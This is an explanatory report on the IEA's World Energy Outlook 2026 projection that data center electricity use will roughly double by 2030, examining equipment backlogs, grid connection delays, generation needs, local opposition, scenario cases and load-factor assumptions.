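# Supply chain bottlenecks and local opposition as limits on AI data center buildout in the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026

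## The IEA outlook and the four limits it names

Data centers are buildings that house computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need to run. Companies have long used them to store files, run websites and stream video. The largest data centers now under construction hold specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a single site can draw as much electricity as a city.

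On 19 November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which studies energy for its member governments, gave data centers a prominent place in the World Energy Outlook (WEO), its flagship annual report on trends in energy supply and demand. The agency projected that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double today's amount. It also named four factors that could slow this growth: the supply of equipment, delays to substations and transmission lines, the need for dependable generation, and opposition from local communities. AI chips need electricity to run, so the number of sites with power by 2030 will limit how much AI computing is possible by then.

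### The agency and its scenarios

Governments created the IEA after the 1973 oil shock, according to remarks by its executive director, Fatih Birol, reported in NEI Magazine. Its work has since spread from oil to gas, coal, renewables, electricity markets and energy efficiency. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA special report from April 2026, lists 32 member countries and refers to 13 "association" countries, which have a looser status. The agency collects data, runs models and argues for policies, but it does not license power plants or approve data centers. Ministries, utilities and investors use its numbers when they plan.

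The WEO is built around scenarios, each a worked-out answer to an "if" question. In the 2025 edition, *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), the IEA stressed that none of its scenarios "is a forecast". Two of that year's three, the Current Policies Scenario and the Stated Policies Scenario, fix a set of starting conditions and follow them forward. The third, the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, starts from a climate goal and works out a path to it. The first two differ in which policies the modelers count. According to Argus Media, the Current Policies Scenario counts policies and regulations already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds some that governments have proposed but not formally adopted, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them.

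Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the figure of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours to the Stated Policies Scenario, so the figure is conditional on the policies that scenario includes. The IEA publishes forecasts elsewhere, such as in its annual electricity report, which covers the five years to 2030 and was introduced in the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). If a state legislature bans new data centers for two years, or a government speeds up permits for power lines, after the modelers have closed their list of policies, the scenario won't reflect the change. The 1,000 terawatt-hours can therefore turn out wrong without the agency having made a mistake.

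The IEA had already allowed for bottlenecks when it set its outlook for 2030. In its June 2026 slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the agency explained that its central outlook for data center demand had stayed close to the path it published in 2025 because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains were constraining near-term growth. The slides predate the WEO by five months, so strictly they describe an earlier central case. But anyone who lowers the 1,000 terawatt-hours to account for scarce transformers is probably counting the scarcity twice. The agency may still have allowed for too much delay or too little.

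The Stated Policies Scenario also has total data center demand growing no faster than it already does. Doubling by 2030 means growth of about 15% a year counting from 2025, or about 19% counting from 2026. Demand grew by almost 20% in 2025, according to the June slides, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts that year's growth for AI-focused sites alone at 50%. Investment is large enough to support faster expansion. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports the WEO's figures as $565 billion of data center investment in 2025 and about $4 trillion in total by 2030.

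### Power, energy and the size of the projection

The rest of this report uses two units that press accounts often confuse. Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the total amount it uses over a period. A data center that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

That conversion lets readers check the IEA's numbers against each other. Using 1,000 TWh in 2030 would mean an average draw of about 114 GW. The Brazilian newspaper Estadão's report *Data centers devem elevar emissões de carbono em 70% até 2030* says the world's data centers have a capacity of 120 GW today, and that the agency expects another 120 GW by 2030, three quarters of it for AI. The load factor, which is the ratio of average use to maximum capacity, would thus be a little under half in 2030. It is the same today, since 500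 TWh a year is an average of 57 GW on a capacity of 120 GW. Load factors stay well below 100% because owners install spare capacity, servers are not always busy, and new sites take months or years to fill with machines.

Fuel use and emissions depend mostly on energy. Power lines, transformers and power plants have to meet the year's highest demand, so engineers size them by power. Data center delays come mostly from local shortages of power, which is why an industry that uses a small share of the world's electricity can strain the grids it connects to.

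*Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) puts data centers' share of global electricity demand at only approximately 3% in 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that world demand will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centers would account for roughly a tenth of that increase, and factories, electric vehicles, air conditioners and other uses for the rest.

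In some major markets, however, the planned data centers would need more electricity than the area's entire present peak load if developers built all of them, 金融界 reported. For example, a region with a peak demand of 10 GW might receive plans for data centers that need another 11 GW, most of it through the night as well. Its utilities took decades to build the lines, substations and plants that meet the present peak with some margin. If all the data centers were built, the region would have to more than double that system within the few years in which developers hope to open them. Developers drop many plans, but a utility has to decide what to build before it knows which ones.

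The IEA compares both the power demand and the annual electricity use of AI data centers with the United Kingdom's. The 93 large AI sites that the agency follows by satellite would together draw about 50 GW once complete, roughly the UK's peak demand. AI data centers of all sizes would add 350 TWh a year by 2030. Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek broadcaster's summary of coverage in The Guardian, reports that this is more than Britain uses in a year. The two figures cover different groups of sites, so one does not convert into the other.

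### One data center from announcement to switching on

The 93 sites total 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW each, so a hypothetical 500 MW site can serve as an example of these projects.

The developer first looks for land close to a high-voltage line, with fiber-optic cable and usually water within reach. It often starts by paying for an option, which is a right to buy the land later at an agreed price. It may hold options in several places while it finds out which utility can offer power soonest. A public announcement can come at any time after the search begins, whether after years of preparation or before the developer has secured anything, and the announcement alone does not commit anyone to build.

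The developer then pursues two sets of applications in parallel. The first goes to local and regional authorities. A county board or town council decides whether the land may hold a data center, and environmental agencies rule on matters such as backup generator exhaust and water use. Many of these decisions involve public hearings. The second goes to the utility or grid operator, whose engineers model what would happen to the surrounding network if a new customer drew 500 megawatts, including on a day when an important line fails. They tell the developer what new equipment the grid needs, who pays for it, and when the connection could be ready. The developer stays in the connection queue without a firm date until it signs an agreement on those terms, usually with a deposit.

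Equipment orders overlap with both. The site needs transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to levels the buildings can use, switchgear (the switches and breakers that route current and cut it off in a fault), backup generators, cooling machinery and chips. A developer who waited for every permit before ordering a transformer would lose years, so large companies order early and risk owning equipment for a site they may never build. Chips tend to come late in the sequence because they lose value quickly once a better generation is on sale.

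Construction cannot start without the land and the main permits, but it can start before the full grid connection is ready because builders need only a small power supply. While they put up the halls, the utility builds a substation, where transformers and switches link high-voltage lines to the site, and sometimes a new transmission line. The line needs its own land and permits, along a route that may cross dozens of properties. Finally, the utility energizes the substation, technicians test the electrical and cooling systems under load, and the operator brings the machines into service one hall at a time.

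Such a project cannot open until the slowest of these parallel jobs is done, so finishing the buildings early gains a developer nothing if the substation is late. In his summary of the outlook, O'Sullivan writes that a data center takes two or three years to build, a high-voltage line or new substation takes roughly twice as long, and a grid expansion plan can take 10 to 15 years. He also puts the wait for a power transformer at 24 to 48 months, when 6 to 12 months used to be normal. These are round figures from a secondhand account, but they are of the same order as those in the agency's June slides, which show delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines and two kinds of chip manufacturing on a single scale marked up to six years.

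The table below applies O'Sullivan's durations to the 500-megawatt site, under the optimistic assumption that every job starts in January 2027 with its permits already granted.

| Job | Duration | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing the data center | 2 to 3 years | 2029 to 2030 |
| Delivery of power transformers | 2 to 4 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| New substation or high-voltage line | about 4 to 6 years | 2031 to 2033 |

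On these figures, a project that starts now and needs a new power line will miss 2030 even if nobody objects and every supplier delivers on time. Most sites that open by 2030 will rely on lines that already exist or are well under way, or on another source of power.

### How each limit holds up a project

In its April analysis, the IEA described the general problem as AI moving faster than the "physical, social and economic systems that underpin it." The four limits in the WEO are specific points at which a data center has to wait for these slower systems before it can open.

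Equipment supply is the plainest of the four limits. A data center cannot open if one essential item is missing, even one that is cheap compared with the chips, and a manufacturer with a full order book can raise output only by building or enlarging factories, which also takes years. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the IEA's warning that the rapid expansion of AI hardware is disrupting equipment supply chains as well as straining grids. Orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, an account of the IEA's April report. The agency's June slides also list memory chips and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory into one unit, as supply bottlenecks.

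Because of delays to substations and transmission lines, a developer may wait years for a grid agreement and, after signing it, wait again while the utility builds. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide were stalled in connection queues when the IEA published its electricity report in early 2026. That total includes power plants and batteries as well as data centers, and it is about twenty times the data center capacity that the agency expects the world to add by 2030. It therefore shows how congested the grids are but is little help in estimating how many data centers the congestion has delayed. Kitson reports that the agency's remedy is more investment in grids, which it called urgent.

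Dependable generation is supply that a grid operator can count on when needed, such as gas, nuclear, hydro, or renewables backed by enough storage. Large data centers draw power day and night, so a company can contract for as much solar energy in a year as its site consumes and still leave the grid short on a winter evening. If the operator does not expect to have enough plants to cover the peak hour with the new site included, it may postpone the connection or make it conditional on the site cutting its use when supply is tight. The IEA measures this limit mostly by the plants that companies propose in response. In August 2026 there were plans in the United States for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to data centers, Estadão reported. That is one and a half times the data center capacity the agency expects the whole world to add by 2030, which suggests that developers will postpone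 or abandon many of those plants.

Local opposition can stop a project, while the other limits usually delay it. A council can refuse to rezone the land, residents can sue over a permit, and a county or state can declare a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building new sites. Opponents of a transmission line can also hold up a data center many miles away. Local opposition is the one limit that the IEA names but does not measure. Eco-Business, writing about the April report, says public opposition is growing in some jurisdictions over electricity prices and water, but gives no count of projects or gigawatts.

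Even the figures for equipment, grids and generation cover only orders placed, projects in line and plants proposed. None of them shows how many terawatt-hours data centers will fail to use in 2030. Estimates for each limit could not be added together either, because a developer who escapes one limit often runs into another. In the United States, some developers have turned to onsite gas plants because grid connections are slow. Eco-Business reports that the IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of such capacity could be supplying data centers worldwide by 2030. These developers no longer depend on the utility's new line, but they have to find turbines in a market where orders have jumped and ask the neighbors to accept a power station as well as a data center.

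## How much of the planned capacity forecasters expect to be built

Developers have announced far more data centers than the IEA expects to open by 2030. In Texas alone, they have requested grid connections totaling 160 GW, more than three times what the agency expects the whole United States to add between 2025 and 2030. In its April report, the IEA warned against treating lists of planned projects as forecasts, because "only a limited and uncertain share of the pipeline" may ever open. The agency bases its own projection on the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship and calculates how much electricity they will use.

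### From server shipments to electricity demand

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed the method over the past two decades, and the IEA applies it worldwide. The main input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. The market research firm IDC supplies figures for 2019 to 2028, some recorded and some projected, and the IEA checks them against other sources, including the research firms Omdia and SemiAnalysis. The IEA calculates the number of servers in use from shipments and typical server lifetimes, then adds storage drives and the network equipment inside data centers.

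Next comes the power that each server draws. A server uses some electricity when idle and more as it works harder, so the agency calculates its average draw like this:

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

Utilization is the share of a server's computing capacity in use. A hypothetical server that draws 2 kilowatts (kW) when idle and 10 kW at maximum would average 6 kW at 50% utilization.

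The building also needs electricity for cooling, power conversion and lighting. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. The agency expects a PUE in 2030 of 1.10 at hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities of companies such as Google and Microsoft, and 1.71 at enterprise data centers, which companies run for their own use. The 6 kW server would need 6.6 kW in a hyperscale building and 10.3 kW in an enterprise one. The agency repeats the calculation for each type of data center and each region, then adds up the results.

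In the April report's central projection, the Base Case, the world has 174 GW of computing equipment in 2030, drawing 84 GW on average. Overhead of 29% raises the average to 108 GW, or 945 TWh over the year. If overhead stayed at its 2025 level of 38%, the same servers would need about 65 TWh more.

The IEA accounts for bottlenecks through the shipment figures and the assumptions behind its different cases. Its published equations have no term for substation delays or refused permits. The most concrete limit it cites is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Analysts estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, which the IEA considers broadly in line with the growth in its Base Case.

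Estimating electricity use by counting servers avoids having to guess how many questions people will ask chatbots in 2030, but it assumes that every server goes into a powered building soon after delivery. If construction and grid connections fell further behind chip production, some servers would sit in storage and the estimate would be too high, at least until buyers cut their orders.

### The four cases and the 2030 figure

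The IEA sets out three alternatives to its Base Case. In the Lift-Off Case, people and companies adopt AI faster, while manufacturers and governments gradually clear the bottlenecks. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI services is the same as in the Base Case, but each task uses less electricity. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, investment is weaker, and local constraints and electricity supply cause delays.

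| Case | 2030 capacity | 2030 electricity use | 2035 capacity | 2035 electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 241 GW | 1,008 TWh | 383 GW | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | 226 GW | 945 TWh | 277 GW | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 205 GW | 868 TWh | 231 GW | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | 200 GW | 833 TWh | 218 GW | 942 TWh |

The highest and lowest cases are only 175 TWh apart in 2030, but almost 700 TWh apart in 2035. The agency says this is because shortages limit growth over the next few years even in the optimistic case. A new chip factory takes about two years to start producing, and grid connections often take longer, so what companies spend now to clear bottlenecks will add little capacity before the end of the decade. The shortages should ease after 2030, and the agency thinks demand could then grow faster than it expects.

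In the IEA's central scenario, the Base Case, data center capacity grows by 112 GW between 2025 and 2030 but by only 51 GW in the following five years. Growth speeds up after 2030 only in the Lift-Off Case, which adds 127 GW in the first period and 142 GW in the second. The agency calls all its 2035 figures exploratory.

Of the four cases, Headwinds comes closest to an official estimate of how much delays could reduce data center buildout. It has 26 GW less capacity than the Base Case in 2030 and uses 112 TWh less electricity. But the case also assumes weak demand for AI, and these figures don't separate its effect from that of missing grid connections.

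The IEA's central projection for data center electricity demand in 2030 has changed little. Its first special report on AI, in April 2025, put demand at about 945 TWh. The agency kept that figure a year later, rounding it to 950 TWh, and the WEO raised it to about 1,000 TWh in November 2026. The IEA describes demand growth in 2025 as in line with its projections, although a single year is weak evidence that they are accurate.

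The optimistic Lift-Off Case changed much more. In 2025 it projected that electricity use would triple by 2030, to around 1,250 TWh if measured from 2024. By April 2026 the IEA had cut the 2030 figure to 1,008 TWh, roughly a fifth less, even though investment had boomed.

The WEO's central figures are now almost identical to that reduced Lift-Off Case. The 120 GW of existing capacity and 120 GW of additions that Estadão reported total 240 GW, compared with 241 GW in the April table, and the electricity figures are 1,000 TWh and 1,008 TWh. The agency may have become more optimistic over the summer and made its former fast case its central one. Some of the apparent increase in electricity could also come from rounding or a change of measure. In April the IEA also projected that power plants would generate over 1,000 TWh for data centers in 2030, more than the 945 TWh the sites would consume,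 presumably because grids lose some electricity on the way. Grid losses would not explain the higher capacity, however, so at least part of the upgrade is probably real.

### Counting construction sites from space

Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on shipment forecasts. For its April report, the IEA used them to examine 21 very large AI data centers in the United States, each designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW. It estimated each site's capacity from the floor space completed. By early 2026 the 21 sites had a combined capacity of more than 6 GW, three times as much as 18 months earlier.

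If one site is designed for 5 GW and each of the others for at least 600 MW, their combined planned capacity is at least 17 GW. The completed buildings therefore accounted for at most about 40% of the planned total, and possibly far less.

By November the agency had widened its tracking to 93 sites and 50 GW, and *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the same figures. 金融界 adds that capacity grew tenfold in two years. That must refer to the tracked AI sites, because the capacity of all the world's data centers rose by only about 37% between 2023 and 2025. The tenfold growth is hard to compare with April's tripling because by November the agency was tracking more than four times as many sites and measuring growth over a longer period.

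Floor space is an imperfect measure of working capacity. Estimates based on it can be too high, because a finished hall may have no servers or no power. They can also be too low, because the power used per square metre is rising quickly. A rack (a cabinet of servers) with Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 130 kW, and the company has announced racks of 600 kW. Analysts who assume the older density will underestimate the capacity of a hall built for the newer racks.

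The agency follows projects with visible construction, so its sample will show fast growth even if many other announced projects are never built. The sample is good evidence that companies can put up enormous buildings quickly, but it is little help in estimating how many announced projects get built.

The 93 sites also fall well short of the forecast. About 90 GW of the 120 GW of new capacity in the WEO, or three quarters, is for AI. Even if every tracked site reached its full size by 2030, developers would still have to find more than 40 GW elsewhere, at smaller sites, in existing data centers or at campuses not yet under construction. Data centers take two or three years to build, so many of those projects would have to break ground by 2028, in places where the grid already has room.

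The IEA found slower progress in a second satellite survey, which tracked 63 power plants that developers plan to build at data centers. These plants also total 50 GW, but they are a separate group from the 93 AI sites.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No work on site | nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

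Over twelve months, developers started work on about 15% of the planned capacity, and the completed share stayed the same. At that pace, construction of the last of these plants would start in early 2031. Developers may well speed up as turbines arrive, but few of these plants can be running at data centers before 2028.

Neither survey, as published, compares progress with the opening dates that developers originally announced, so the surveys measure how fast projects are being built but not how late they are. For example, a 5 GW campus that was always planned to open in stages could be on schedule or three years behind when 1 GW is complete.

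The IEA uses other organizations' lists of individual projects alongside its own. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that catalogs energy projects around the world, supplied the list of power plants for the satellite survey. For the Middle East, the IEA relies on Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The region's planned gigawatt-scale sites have about ten times the capacity of all its existing data centers. The agency says that most gigawatt-scale projects worldwide are at a very early stage, and that delaying or canceling just one could change the outlook for a whole country.

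### Checking the energy figure against the capacity figure

The WEO's totals imply a load factor of a little under half, and so does the growth alone. The increase from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 1,000 TWh in 2030 is about 515 TWh, equivalent to 59 GW running all year, or 49% of the 120 GW of new capacity.

The April tables give 48% for data centers worldwide in both 2025 and 2030, so the two figures are compatible. This is weak evidence of how heavily real data centers will be used, because both figures come from the same agency's modeling.

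For simplicity, the calculation also assumes that existing data centers will use as much electricity in 2030 as they do now, although operators will replace many of their servers, and that all the new capacity is ready on 1 January 2030. If developers instead added 24 GW a year at a steady pace, with the last 24 GW opening during 2030, the average new capacity that year would be 108 GW and the load factor 54%. Starting from the rounded figure of 500 TWh instead of 485 TWh lowers the original result to 48%.

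Measurements at working data centers suggest that the true figure could be higher. The IEA reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body, found that the hyperscale sites it examined used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average. The average was 57% for smaller colocation sites, where several customers rent space for their servers. For 2030, the IEA assumes 51% for hyperscale sites and 47% for colocation sites.

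If the higher load factors applied to all the hyperscale and colocation capacity in the Base Case, the world's data centers would use about 1,200 TWh in 2030 instead of 945 TWh. That difference is larger than the gap between the Headwinds and Lift-Off Cases. The 1,200 TWh figure is probably too high, because the institute measured load against the size of the grid connection, while the IEA measures it against the rated power of the installed equipment, which can be larger. Even so, a modest error in the load factor affects projected electricity use as much as a large error in the number of data centers built.

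The capacity needed to support a given amount of electricity use also depends on the load factor. Developers could reach the extra 515 TWh with 98 GW of new capacity at a 60% load factor, but would need 147 GW at 40%. When grid connections are scarce, operators have a strong reason to use each one more fully, which could reduce the effect of delays on total electricity use.

### Announced plans compared with expected construction

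Critics of the AI boom argue that developers' plans contain a lot of speculation. How true this is depends on which list of plans you use. The table compares several of these lists with what the IEA expected in April.

| Market | Plans | Expected by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale and colocation sites worldwide | Enough to at least double the 85 GW in place | 86 GW more |
| United States | 160 GW of connection requests in Texas alone | 48 GW more nationwide |
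| Europe | EU pipeline equal to 2.3 times existing capacity | About 60% more in the wider region |
| Middle East | Almost 10 GW | 0.3 GW more |
| Onsite gas plants worldwide | Over 100 GW | 15 to 27 GW in use |

The Texas requests clearly overstate how much will be built, since a developer can submit requests in several places for a project it will build only once. The gap is nearly as wide for onsite gas plants. The agency estimates that between 15% and 27% of their planned capacity would be supplying data centers by 2030.

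The worldwide list of commercial projects, which comes from Omdia's database, looks much more realistic. The agency's description implies a minimum size for this pipeline, and the expected additions are about that large. The agency expects some listed projects to fail and some projects not yet announced to be ready by 2030.

The Middle East figure probably reflects the agency's method more than any judgment about particular projects. To divide the world total among regions, the agency relies heavily on market data from IDC, past data center revenues and a 2016 World Bank index of how widely people, companies and governments use digital technology. It also consults project databases, but this approach will tend to miss a country that goes from almost no data centers to a few enormous ones. A single 1 GW campus would more than triple the region's 0.4 GW and make the forecast of 0.7 GW far too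 low.

Speculative building also happens in China, under a very different system. Senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centers, and developers have recently canceled many projects. The IEA nevertheless expects Chinese capacity to rise from 28 GW to 67 GW by 2030, faster growth than in the United States.

A deeper criticism is that even well-financed projects may be speculative if too few customers want what they produce. The IEA calculates that 10 billion AI queries a day, about the number of internet searches made worldwide, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each, less than 1% of what data centers already consume. Text chatbots therefore could not fill the capacity that companies are planning.

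The plans make sense only if people use AI in ways that take far more electricity. Kauf (2026) writes in *Powering the Digital Economy*, the agency's June slides, that the projected growth "rests on the rise of new modes" such as AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. According to the April report, the main chips alone use about 50 watt-hours for one agent task with extended reasoning. Ten billion such tasks a day would use more than 180 TWh a year, about half the growth in AI demand that the WEO projects. Agents are already in wide use, so the assumption is reasonable, but AI companies have not published how they plan to divide their planned capacity among agents, video, training and other uses.

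### The case that the IEA is too cautious

Other critics think the agency's forecast is too low. In the Base Case, electricity use at AI-focused data centers slightly more than triples from 2025 to 2030, which is growth of roughly 25% a year. It grew 50% in 2025, so the agency expects the growth rate to halve almost immediately.

The IEA's investment forecast also leaves little room for the largest technology and cloud companies to increase their spending, or for anyone else to invest. These companies plan $715 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, 75% more than the year before, according to the IEA. If they held it at that level for five years, they would spend about $3.6 trillion. The agency estimates that data center investment worldwide will total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030. The comparison is inexact because some of the companies' money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses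 and delivery vans.

The forecast for AI chips is similarly restrained. In the Base Case, annual shipments of accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI calculations, reach 2.2 times their 2025 level by 2030. If shipments rose as fast as spending in 2026, more than half of that increase would occur in that year alone. Shipments have probably risen more slowly than spending, because higher memory prices mean that a dollar now buys fewer chips. Still, analysts estimate that memory supply through 2027 could support up to 25 GW of AI servers a year, more than the roughly 20 GW a year that the Base Case reaches by 2030.

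The IEA's 2.2-fold increase matches the industry's projections because the agency took it from them, using Omdia's figures, so the agreement doesn't show that the projection is right. If Omdia and IDC underestimate how many servers manufacturers will ship, the IEA will too.

The agency's best defense is that companies cannot buy everything a data center needs on short notice, even if they have the money. Investment plans were already rising steeply when the agency cut the 2030 figure in its Lift-Off Case, and growth in total data center demand in 2025 still matched its projection. Finance could also become a limit. The big technology companies' spending will absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate in 2026, and they borrowed about $200 billion in 2025. Advanced AI data centers cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kW including the computers, so the 93 tracked sites alone would cost $2 trillion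 to $2.5 trillion at full size, more than half of all the investment the agency expects by 2030.

The critics have the stronger case on chips and spending, and the WEO's higher figure moves toward their view. The forecast looks less conservative on buildings and grid connections, because it already requires much more AI capacity than satellite images show under construction. If electricity use in 2030 turns out well above 1,000 TWh, much of the excess will probably come from operators running their sites above the 48% load factor in the agency's tables. Raising the Base Case's load factor to 55% would add more than 140 TWh without any new substations.

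## Order books and delivery times for equipment and chips

To add 120 GW of data centers by 2030, developers have to buy transformers, switches, cables and memory chips from factories with long order backlogs, and many also want gas turbines. The IEA's April report put the wait at two to three years for transformers and around five years for turbines, using figures published in 2025 by Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy. Manufacturers have since reported several more quarters of fast-growing orders, and their results can be used to check the older figures.

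### What lead times and backlogs measure

Consultancies usually learn lead times by asking manufacturers and buyers how long a new order would take. These quoted times are longer than the average wait for equipment arriving now, which was ordered when the queue was shorter. For example, a transformer that arrives this month after two years may come from a factory that now quotes three years.

The largest buyers often avoid the quoted wait by reserving production slots years ahead, sometimes before choosing a site. A technology company with slots for 2028 could pick a site in 2027 and receive its transformers a year later, while a small developer that first ordered in 2027 would join the back of the queue. Quoted lead times are therefore a better guide to how long newcomers will wait than to how long the companies building most of the AI capacity will.

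A backlog is the total of orders a manufacturer has accepted but not yet delivered. Backlogs are easier to follow than lead times because listed companies publish them every quarter, but companies count different things. GE Vernova, an American maker of turbines and grid equipment, includes both signed orders and slot reservations in its turbine total, according to an October 2025 report in the trade publication Utility Dive. A customer with a reservation has secured a place in the production schedule but has not yet ordered the turbine.

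Backlogs measured in dollars are even harder to interpret. GE Vernova's stood at $176 billion at the end of June 2026, according to 金融界, and it includes maintenance contracts as well as new machines. It also rises when prices rise, even if the number of machines stays the same. In the first quarter of 2026, GE Vernova reported that its backlog had grown by $13 billion, but $5 billion of that came from existing orders at Prolec GE, a transformer maker it had just acquired.

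### Large power transformers

A data center reduces the voltage of grid power in stages, from hundreds of thousands of volts to a few hundred. Large transformers at the substation make the first and biggest reduction, and smaller ones near the server halls make the rest. A 500 MW site, for example, might have three large 250 MW transformers, so that two could carry the whole load if the third failed.

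The main manufacturers of large transformers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, the South Korean companies Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric, and several Chinese firms. They build each transformer to order. Workers stack thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetizes easily in one direction, into a core that weighs many tons. They wind insulated copper into coils, largely by hand, and fit the coils around the core. They then dry the assembly for days, seal it in a tank and fill the tank with oil. Engineers test the finished transformer at voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers have to reopen it.

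Each of these steps limits how fast a factory can grow. Few steel mills make the special steel, winders need long training, and a test hall can handle only so many transformers a month. A company that doubles its winding shop but not its test hall gains little. Owners also worry that customers who have bought enough transformers during the boom may not return for a long time, because transformers last for decades.

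The IEA's range of two to three years is narrower than the two to four years in O'Sullivan's November summary of the WEO. The ranges may cover different transformer sizes, but together they suggest that the wait did not shorten in 2026 and may have lengthened. In April, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* described transformer supply as tighter than a year earlier.

Data centers have quickly become major customers for this equipment. GE Vernova's electrification business, which makes transformers and switchgear, took $600 million of orders from hyperscale data centers in 2024, and Utility Dive reported $900 million for 2025 up to October. In the first half of 2026, data centers ordered $5 billion of equipment, about 38% of the business's orders, according to 金融界. The 2026 figure may cover more kinds of data center than the earlier ones, but that could explain only part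 of the increase.

Utilities accounted for the other 62%. They need transformers to replace aging equipment and make the grid more reliable, and they would keep buying if the AI boom ended. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein, cited by 金融界, expects a slowdown in data center demand to relieve the shortage of generation but do almost nothing for the grid. Her argument is persuasive for transformers, though "almost nothing" may be too strong, because this one large supplier would lose more than a third of its demand if data centers stopped ordering.

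Prolec GE's plans give some idea of how quickly manufacturers can increase production. The company has put about $300 million into expanding factories in the United States and Mexico, and it expects its capital spending to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028. These details come from StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of GE Vernova's October 2025 investor call.

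According to the same summary, managers saw no obvious capacity bottleneck at Prolec at the time. They were discussing whether the company had enough capacity to meet its own growth targets, and a factory can meet such targets even while its customers wait two years or more. Prolec also makes smaller transformers, which may be easier to get than the largest ones.

### Switchgear and cables

Switchgear has to react within a fraction of a second to a short circuit, which at a large data center can send tens of thousands of amperes through equipment designed for far less. The main manufacturers, including ABB, Schneider Electric, Siemens and Eaton, have to prove each new design in specialized high-power laboratories, so a newcomer can't enter the market quickly. A data center needs switchgear at every level from the substation to the server hall, so it buys many more sets of switchgear than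 large transformers.

High-voltage underground cables are also difficult to make. A machine forms thick plastic insulation around the metal conductor in one continuous run, often inside a tall tower so that the soft plastic doesn't sag to one side. A speck of dirt in the insulation can make the cable fail years later. The leading European manufacturers, Prysmian, Nexans and NKT, also supply offshore wind farms and undersea links between countries, which need very long cables that occupy factories for months. Overhead lines use bare conductors, which are much easier to produce. A cable shortage will therefore probably affect data centers mostly through the utility's projects, especially where a new line has to run underground.

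In April, the IEA named switchgear among the supply chains that could constrain data centers, but its chart of bottlenecks leaves out switchgear and cables. Both may be less scarce than transformers, or the agency may have lacked comparable figures. Data centers compete with utilities and factories for switchgear, as they do for transformers.

Changes in server design add to the demand for electrical equipment. The power density of AI servers increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. The agency thinks this will test how quickly manufacturers can expand production of transformers and power electronics, the devices that convert and control electricity on its way to the chips. Some of this equipment depends on materials or parts from a few producers, notably in China. Suppliers also have to develop products for the denser racks while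 increasing production of existing products, and both jobs need the same engineers.

### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns gas and uses the hot exhaust to drive a generator. The largest models, called large-frame or heavy-duty turbines, can produce several hundred megawatts each. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi make most of them.

The first rows of blades in a gas turbine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Foundries cast them from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, with tiny channels for cooling air. Few foundries can make these blades, and aircraft engine makers buy similar parts from them. A turbine company can add assembly halls and workers within a year or two but may still have to wait for blades.

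GE Vernova's order book has grown faster than the company expected. In October 2025, chief executive Scott Strazik said turbine orders and reservations should approach 70 GW by December. GE Vernova later reported that they rose from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of the year. They reached 100 GW by the end of March 2026 and 116 GW by the end of June (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The quarterly increase has shrunk a little, from 21 GW to 17 GW and then 16 GW.

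*Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives all three companies' figures for the quarter that ended in June.

| Manufacturer | Turbine backlog | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | From 20 GW a year to 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | Capacity for 15 more turbines, after adding about 30 medium-sized ones since 2025 |
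| Mitsubishi | 32 to 35 GW | Double the 2024 capacity |

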